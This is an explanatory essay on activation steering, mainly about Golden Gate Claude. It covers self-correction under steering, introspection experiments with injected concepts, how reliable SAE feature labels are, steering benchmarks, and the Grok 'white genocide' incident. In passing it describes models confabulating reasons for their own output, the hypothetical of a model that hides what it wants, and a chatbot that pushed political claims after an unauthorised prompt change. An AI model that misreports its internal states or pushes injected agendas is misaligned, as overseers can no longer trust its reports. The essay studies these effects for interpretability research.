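McKenzie and colleagues are more interested in what happens after the restart, while the steering is still on. They rated steered text using a simpler relevance score. It scored 8.7 with no opening to guide it, 30.4 when it followed a clean, on-topic opening, and 54.5 when the model wrote it after restarting. A relevant opening therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

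The other half might come from internal resistance to the steering, or from the corrective wording being an especially strong cue. Selection could also explain some of it. The study defines resistance as a case in which the last attempt beat the first, so the 54.5 comes from answers already known to have recovered. The continuations of the clean openings were not selected this way.

The 26 features in the table are the best evidence that something inside the model contributes to the restarts. The researchers found them by looking for features that responded differently to questions paired with their own answers than to questions paired with randomly shuffled answers. Switching them off cut the share of answers with a restart by 25%, while switching off random features of similar activity did not reduce it. Some of the 26 have labels about hesitation or correcting mistakes, but others are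 about document formatting. Eight were more active on relevant answers than on irrelevant ones, and switching off those eight also reduced restarts. On 20 new questions, switching off all 26 reduced successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8% of answers, a difference of about three answers out of 240.

Getting a model to restart more often is much easier than getting its restarts to work. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to watch for digressions and return to the subject, it restarted about four times as often, but still only about half of the restarts helped. The smaller Llama restarted more often as it was trained on more examples of self-correction, but it got no better at recovering.

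### What a low rate says about the original task

The 3.8% rate counts only answers that announce a restart, so it doesn't show that steering usually replaces the model's aim of answering the question. It leaves out answers in which the model drifts back to the subject without comment, and answers in which it works on the task throughout but does it badly. Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe for Simon Willison kept the form of a recipe, so the request was still shaping the answer even though the content had become about the bridge.

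When steering stops and the same model continues answering the same question, it recovers far more often. This also suggests that its failures under steering come at least partly from interference with a task it would otherwise do.

Successful restarts are also weak evidence of a goal. The user's question stays in the text throughout, so a model trained to give relevant answers may return to it simply because a relevant sentence has become likely again. But staying on topic against a continuous push does resemble getting around an obstacle, which is one sign of a goal, so it matters how much of the 54.5 is due to selection.

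The restarts are modest evidence against the idea that steering installs a goal of its own. When the steered Llama explicitly changed course, it abandoned the amplified topic, and an instruction to watch for distractions made it do so more often. A model that wanted to talk about body positions would have had little reason to comply. But people can also obey an instruction that goes against what they want.

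Few of Golden Gate Claude's replies survive, and restarts would probably be rare in them anyway. If it started over in 7.4% of replies, as Llama 3.3 70B did, and each reply was independent, a fifteen-reply chat like Issa Rice's would have a $0.926^{15}$, or about 32%, chance of containing no restart, so we can infer very little from the absence of one there.

### Noticing an injected concept

A model can also be aware of an amplified concept without correcting anything. Transformer reports that Golden Gate Claude helped inspire a study of this by Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the original feature paper. Lindsey had seen the model react to its own strange output and wondered whether a model could also detect the strange internal state that produced it.

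Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for many other words. The model then read a message from a researcher who claimed to inject "thoughts" into its mind on half of the trials. A question followed, asking whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey began adding the vector just before this question.

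A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude, was also tested, but Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

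These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose that half of the trials have an injection. If a model with a 20% success rate and no false alarms fails to report the thought, the probability that there was one drops only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

A successful report is strong evidence by comparison. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, about the highest compatible with no false alarms in 100 trials, a successful report would make it 87% likely that a concept had been amplified.

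To check whether the injections just made the model say yes, Lindsey asked it 20 unrelated questions to which the right answer is no. Yeses did not increase at the strength used in the main experiment. One of the questions listed in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is "Do you have a physical form?", which is almost what researchers had asked the clamped Sonnet when it said that it was the bridge. The two results don't conflict, since the models, concepts and strengths all differed, but they suggest that a model can have a concept active enough to report without starting to claim that it has a body.

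### Immediate awareness and reading one's own words

The timing of a model's report matters because the model can learn about its state from its own text. Lindsey remarks that a model steered to obsess about a concept may recognise the obsession after a few sentences. Anyone reading the transcript could do the same, so Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection. An introspective report has to be accurate and has to depend on the state it describes through an internal route, not through what the model has already written.

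Lindsey adds a further condition to rule out a subtler case. Suppose researchers stimulate the concept of love and ask a model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes "love" the most likely next word. The sentence is true and the injection caused it, but the model didn't need to register anything about itself before the last word. A test that first asks whether the model notices an unusual thought is harder to pass this way, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

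Several of the failures in the study resemble Golden Gate Claude:

- With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting any thought and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."
- With "amphitheaters" injected in a later layer, it began to deny noticing anything, used the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of the denial, and then corrected itself.
- At high strengths, the concept took over. With "vegetables" injected, one reply was "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which Lindsey describes as a loss of the model's sense of identity.

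The last of these may be the most similar to "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". It occurred at injection strengths that Lindsey thought were damaging the model, and at which the model was less able to report the concept as foreign.

The scientist's introduction also helped the model considerably in noticing the injected concept. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested real awareness of the concept. Golden Gate Claude's users generally asked about recipes and pelicans, and the researchers hadn't told the model in the conversation that they had amplified a concept.

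### Noticing that something is odd

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, question what the successful reports show. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%, and neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without an injection. The models named the concept correctly much less often, at a rate no higher than 14% at any layer.

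Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes would probably be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, they seem to have detected an anomaly and produced a common, concrete word.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that once a model has said that there is a thought, it names the injected concept correctly because steering makes it talk about that concept. Several results support this. Wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than right ones, as if the steering needed time to override the default guess of "apple". Stopping the steering before the model began its reply sharply reduced correct naming. Putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.

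Some of Qwen's apparent detections may reflect a tendency to say yes. At its most useful settings, it said that it could feel itself having hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. Lederman and Mahowald still think that some detection is genuine, because Qwen said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. At many other layers, however, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had.

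If this is also true of Claude, a correct report that the bridge is on its mind would come partly from salience. The clamp would put the word "bridge" in the report, just as it puts it in a recipe.

Later work supports the detection itself more firmly. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model spoke as its trained assistant, and Macar reports that base models, which have had no assistant training, lack the ability. A clamp that disturbs the assistant persona might therefore also weaken the model's ability to notice it, though nobody has tested this.

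Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) goes further in testing whether Claude can report the content of its internal states. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and found "soccer" in J-Space, the set of internal patterns tied to words that Claude might say. When they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This shows that a report can depend on a particular internal state, but it doesn't fully answer Lederman and Mahowald. The researchers identify J-Space patterns by finding activity that makes Claude more likely to say a word later, so swapping the pattern should also change which word Claude says.

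### Golden Gate Claude's denials

In the chat that riceissa saved, the model denied that it kept mentioning the bridge, but near the end it said that it couldn't resist. The denial might seem to show that the model was unaware of its own state, and the later remark that it was becoming aware.

However, the model should have been able to tell whether it had mentioned the bridge by reading the conversation, so the denial wasn't mainly a failure of introspection. The clamp was also on while the model processed its earlier replies, and may have garbled them or made the word "bridge" stand out less from everything else.

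Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests how the model came to offer an explanation along with the denial. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The model normally called this an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. If Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Injecting the concept only after the word had no such effect, so the model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state.

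The clamp acted on every token, so Golden Gate Claude's earlier states strongly represented the bridge. If Claude 3 Sonnet, like Opus 4.1, judged whether it had intended a word by checking it against those states, its mentions of the bridge would have looked intended. This fits its explanation to Rice that it had "decided to be whimsical" and pretend to be in San Francisco. If so, the model made up a decision to explain why its words matched its earlier states, rather than falsely remembering one.

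The constant clamp may also have made detection harder because Golden Gate Claude never had a period of normal activity in a conversation to compare with. In Lindsey's main injection experiment, the model read an introduction before the injection started, which gave it such a period. Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections by registering activity that differs from what the context leads them to expect. An experimenter could test whether a normal period matters by switching the clamp on halfway through a chat and asking about it in the next message.

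The later admission came just after Rice told the model that it had mentioned the bridge again. An unaltered chatbot can also agree with an accusation, and the model's text contained ample evidence that this one was true. The apple pie reply is slightly better evidence of awareness, since the model caught the lapse without another message from the user. But the request had explicitly banned the bridge, and the model had just written the offending sentence, so it could have noticed the lapse by reading its own text.

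Newer models show signs of registering such lapses internally. When Anthropic told Claude not to think about something, the forbidden concept still appeared in J-Space, often with the words "damn" and "failure". The same pattern in a clamped model would fit the intrusive-topic reading well. But the concept in these tests came from an instruction, and no one has published the same measurement for Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature on.

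### What the model could have told its users

Even a model that reported on itself much more reliably than Golden Gate Claude would have trouble settling whether the cause was belief, salience or desire, because any of the three could lead it to deny that it was mentioning the bridge oddly often. A model that falsely believed it was a bridge would see nothing odd in mentioning one. A model with an overactive topic and poor self-monitoring would not notice the problem, and a model that wanted to keep talking about the bridge might prefer not to admit it. Golden Gate Claude's remark that it couldn't resist is just as ambiguous.

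What a model says about an internal state can also differ from what that state does. Anthropic showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-Space. Claude said the language was French when asked to name it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. A researcher who relied on the first answer would have been wrong about what was guiding the second. Similarly, a clamped model might sincerely say that it is an AI with no interest in bridges while other parts of the network still cause it to mention fog in recipes.

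The introspection experiments have also tested a simpler question than the one about Golden Gate Claude. They check whether a model can report that a concept is active, but the bridge concept is active whether amplifying it creates belief, salience or desire. Lindsey leaves open whether models could report injected propositions or preferences. A useful experiment would inject either the concept of the bridge, the claim that the model is a bridge, or a preference for talking about bridges, and ask the model which kind of injection it had received. The model should answer with a letter, so that the amplified concept can't supply the answer.

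## What successful steering shows about a feature's meaning

An experiment that injected either a concept, a claim or a preference would depend on knowing what each injected vector represents in the model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on text about the bridge, and amplifying it makes the model talk about the bridge. These two facts suggest, but don't prove, that the feature is how the model represents the bridge. Josh Batson compared this to stimulating a nerve and knowing you have found the right one because the arm moves.

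Templeton and colleagues make roughly this argument. They set out to show that the relevant concept is reliably present when a feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. They need the second part because a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model. The steering test was also fairly independent of the labelling. The researchers chose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" by looking only at text that activates the feature, then amplified the feature in conversations where it was off, so a badly wrong label would probably have failed.

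If stimulating a nerve moves an arm, the nerve can move the arm, but you would have to block the nerve to find out whether the arm's ordinary movements depend on it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) borrows a definition of representation that includes this second condition. Under it, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't add without it. To test the bridge feature this way, you would switch it off and see whether Claude gets worse at answering questions about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues switched off other features, but they report no such test for this one. Claude might answer just as well without it by relying on features for "Golden Gate" phrases, famous landmarks and San Francisco.

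### What a label describes

Researchers usually label a feature by its strongest activations, but most activations are weak. Weak activations of the bridge feature often occur on text that has little to do with the bridge, so critics of the paper object that the label describes a small and unusual part of what the feature does.

The usual reply is that strong activations matter more. Suppose the feature is active on 100 tokens. On 95 of them it has strength 1 and the text is about something else, while on the other five it has strength 20 and the text is about the bridge. Most of the activations are unrelated to the bridge, but the five bridge tokens account for 100 of the 195 units of total strength, and each moves the model's internal vector 20 times as far as any of the other tokens does.

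This is a decent defence of the label as a description of the feature at high strength. But weak activations could still contribute to other computations, perhaps in combination with other features. Steering can't settle whether they do, because a tenfold clamp tests only activations at or above the top of the feature's normal range.

A feature's activation can also be a poor guide to its effect. In one of Templeton and colleagues' examples, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to say how John feels. Switching off the features for a desire to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects on the answer "sad". But excluding features that respond to the start of the text, two of the three most active features were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Across this example and one about Kobe Bryant, the correlation between a feature's activation and the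 effect of switching it off was only 0.12.

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries with about 32,000 features per layer. They found some features that work much like the bridge feature. One was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. The unaltered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but amplifying this feature changed the completion to coffee.

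They also found that another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responds to the letters "coff", so it is also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". Researchers who only checked whether amplifying the feature produces talk of coffee might never have noticed that its label was inaccurate.

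The bridge feature almost certainly doesn't have this flaw, because it responds to photographs of the bridge and to its name in several scripts. Ronge and colleagues present selected examples from a small model, so their results don't show how often labels are wrong. But the results do make it risky to generalise from the bridge feature to the many features that were labelled by a language model and that nobody has examined closely.

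A feature's label can identify the right topic without indicating whether amplifying the feature will increase or decrease the related behavior. In Anthropic's October 2024 follow-up on social bias, amplifying a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered the model's bias score, as its label would suggest. But the researchers concluded that a feature with a label about discrimination may affect discriminatory answers without predictably increasing or decreasing them.

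### How a slightly wrong label can pass

When Templeton and colleagues amplified their feature for transit infrastructure and asked the model how to get to a nearby grocery store, it answered "Walk across the bridge". That answer fits the feature's label, but it would also fit the label "bridges", which is too narrow because the feature also responds to trains, ferries and tunnels.

Large clamps make this kind of error easier to miss. If two features' directions have a cosine of 0.3, as in the Alcatraz example, clamping one feature at ten times its maximum also pushes the vector along the other's direction by three times that maximum. The model may therefore talk about the bridge even if the researchers have only found a neighbouring concept.

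The test still rules out most directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the one the model uses for the bridge, so applying the same clamp to a random direction would push the vector along the bridge direction by only 0.16 times the maximum. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that a direction is close to the one the model uses, but weaker evidence that it is exactly that direction. Smaller clamps would make the test stricter, but they often have no interesting effect.

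The same issue affects Templeton and colleagues' comparison of dictionary features with simpler steering vectors, each built from only a few example texts. The simpler vectors worked about as well as the dictionary features for gender bias and agreement. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the dictionary features steered the model usefully.

The five failures suggest that the dictionary finds better directions than those derived from a couple of examples. But the comparison favours the dictionary, since the researchers included only concepts for which its features already worked. The bridge was not among the seven concepts. Where both methods succeed, their success doesn't show which direction the model itself uses.

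### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature that responds to a concept in the input may differ from one that leads the model to write about it. In the nerve comparison, the first is a sensory nerve and the second is a motor nerve. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tried to measure both roles in Google's Gemma 2 models, using 100 random features from each layer.

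They first identified the 20 tokens each feature's direction would favour if it fed straight into the model's output. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To get the output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed tokens became.

Few features scored highly on both. One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Moderate amplification had no clear effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer had a high output score for "hair", and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

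The "primary" example suggests another way that amplifying the bridge feature could make the model talk about the bridge. If the feature only detected the bridge, amplifying it might produce whatever usually follows a mention of the bridge, such as talk of fog, views and tolls. Golden Gate Claude wrote plenty about these things, but it also kept naming the bridge. So either the feature both detects the bridge and promotes talk about it, or later layers produce that talk once the feature has detected the bridge.

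Arad and colleagues' scores might not distinguish between these possibilities. Features in the middle layers, where Anthropic found the bridge feature, tended to score low on both measures. The scores count only particular tokens, so they could easily miss an abstract feature that responds to a description of the bridge and affects the output through several later layers.

### What the benchmarks measure

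Anthropic's demonstration used one hand-picked feature. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods on many concepts, with the same three grades for concept, instruction and fluency that dlouapre later used for the Eiffel Tower. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

The score is zero if any grade is zero, so mentioning the concept often can't make up for gibberish.

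SAE features did badly. Arad and colleagues then repeated the test after removing features with low output scores. These are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, where LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
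| SAE features in Arad and colleagues' test, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features in Arad and colleagues' test, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but not all of it came from choosing better features. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before they removed any features. That rise was about three quarters of the total gain, and they suggest it could be due to different instructions or unstable grading. Filtering out features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

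Later work also finds that the choice of feature matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better steering on three models when features were chosen by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next tokens. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features whose activations best match a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report results close to LoRA's on AxBench after choosing and labelling features with a supervised procedure. Even when they used only the procedure's interpretability-based parts, the features were surprisingly good at causing what their labels described. This result is more favourable to labels than Arad and colleagues' finding that the texts activating a feature reveal little about how well it will steer.

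If researchers choose a feature because amplifying it produces talk of hair, they can't cite that talk as independent confirmation that the feature means hair. They would need a different test, such as whether the feature is active on photographs of hair or whether switching it off makes the model worse at describing people.

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), the full write-up of dlouapre's reproduction, compares steering with a system prompt telling the model to mention the tower in every answer. Over 400 requests, the harmonic mean of an answer's ratings averaged 1.67 for the prompted model and 0.44 for the steered model. Each answer's harmonic mean is either zero or at least 1, so more than half of the steered answers must have received a zero on at least one rating. The steered model's score is for steering by simple addition. Clamping and a penalty on repetition helped, but steering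 still did worse than the prompt.

Louapre also tried steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once, which worked only marginally better than steering one. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's guess that a single feature needs an extreme push because the features that usually activate with it are off. The test is indirect because all eight features represented the tower itself, whereas the features that usually activate with the bridge feature represent other things, such as bridges in general and famous landmarks.

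The benchmarks test whether steering is a good way to control a model, so these scores don't show that the features have the wrong labels. A feature could represent the Eiffel Tower well and still be a poor way to get a fluent paragraph about it.

### A constant push and a variable one

Some of the clumsiness may come from pushing equally hard at every token. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, compared constant steering with steering whose strength depends on the context. At each layer they kept the direction $\mathbf{d}$ fixed and trained a small formula to set the strength from the current vector $\mathbf{h}$:

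$$\alpha = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b, \qquad \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Steering can then be strong where the behaviour is missing and weak or absent where it is already present. The method was tested on nine models, with directions for nine languages and for behaviours such as humour, formality and refusal.

To see which version looked more natural internally, they used the same model with a written instruction as the reference. Lower numbers mean that the model's internal activity was closer to that of the prompted model:

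| Distance from the prompted model | No steering | Constant | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the steering direction | 11.87 | 12.45 | 8.06 |
| Predictions in the last five layers | 9.14 | 7.64 | 5.23 |
| Overall pattern of activity | 17.94 | 16.05 | 14.27 |

Along the steering direction, constant steering left the model slightly further from the prompted model than no steering did, plausibly because it overshot. Constant steering also damaged general knowledge more than context-dependent steering did. Average accuracy on four standard tests was 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with context-dependent steering and 62.3% with constant steering.

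Gurgurov and colleagues used differences between average activations rather than SAE features, and steered at every layer, so their numbers don't carry over to Golden Gate Claude. But both versions of their method used the same directions, so even a good direction can make a model behave strangely, depending on how strongly and when it is applied. This could explain much of Golden Gate Claude's strangeness, such as the seawater in the pretzel recipe, in which case the strangeness is little evidence about whether Anthropic labelled the feature correctly.

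Clamping the feature at a constant value limits what the demonstration can show about ordinary thinking. Claude in that state may be a poor model of how Claude thinks about the bridge when a user asks about it.

### Whether features are the right units

The conclusion that this feature is *the* way the model represents the bridge also assumes that the dictionary divides the model's activity roughly as the model does. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues supported this assumption by comparing features with individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations, and its predictions were significantly better for the features.

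That comparison may make neurons look worse than they are. A neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative would look harder to interpret if both jobs were assessed together instead of separately. If neurons turned out to be mostly understandable, researchers would have less reason to treat a dictionary's features as the model's basic units. The bridge feature might then be a useful summary of what many neurons contribute.

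The steering result would still hold. Adding the bridge direction made Claude talk about the bridge, whether that direction is a basic unit, a combination of smaller ones, or one of several directions that would have worked. But we would have to give up the idea that Anthropic had found a single place where the model keeps the concept.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are somewhat less available as products than they were. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public tool for adjusting the features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In February 2026 the interpretability company added a note that it had deprecated the tool. The note gives no reason, so the deprecation is weak evidence about the method. Researchers were still publishing better ways to choose SAE features in August 2026.

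### Working backwards from a fixation

Anthropic knew what it had changed in Golden Gate Claude and watched what the model did. Outsiders often see only a model's behavior and have to infer what caused it, which is much harder. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Its behavior looked a lot like Golden Gate Claude's, and some observers suspected that someone had clamped a feature.

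xAI gave a more ordinary explanation. It said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began to publish Grok's system prompts.

The observers' guess was reasonable given what they could see, since a prompt and a clamp can both make a model return to one subject whatever the user asks. But a prompt was the likelier cause from the start, because companies change prompts all the time and don't need a dictionary of features to do it. Grok also told some users that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, which is evidence for a prompt because a clamp adds no text for the model to repeat. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a clamped model can invent a reason for what it has written, as Golden Gate Claude seems to have done when it told Issa Rice that it had decided to be whimsical.
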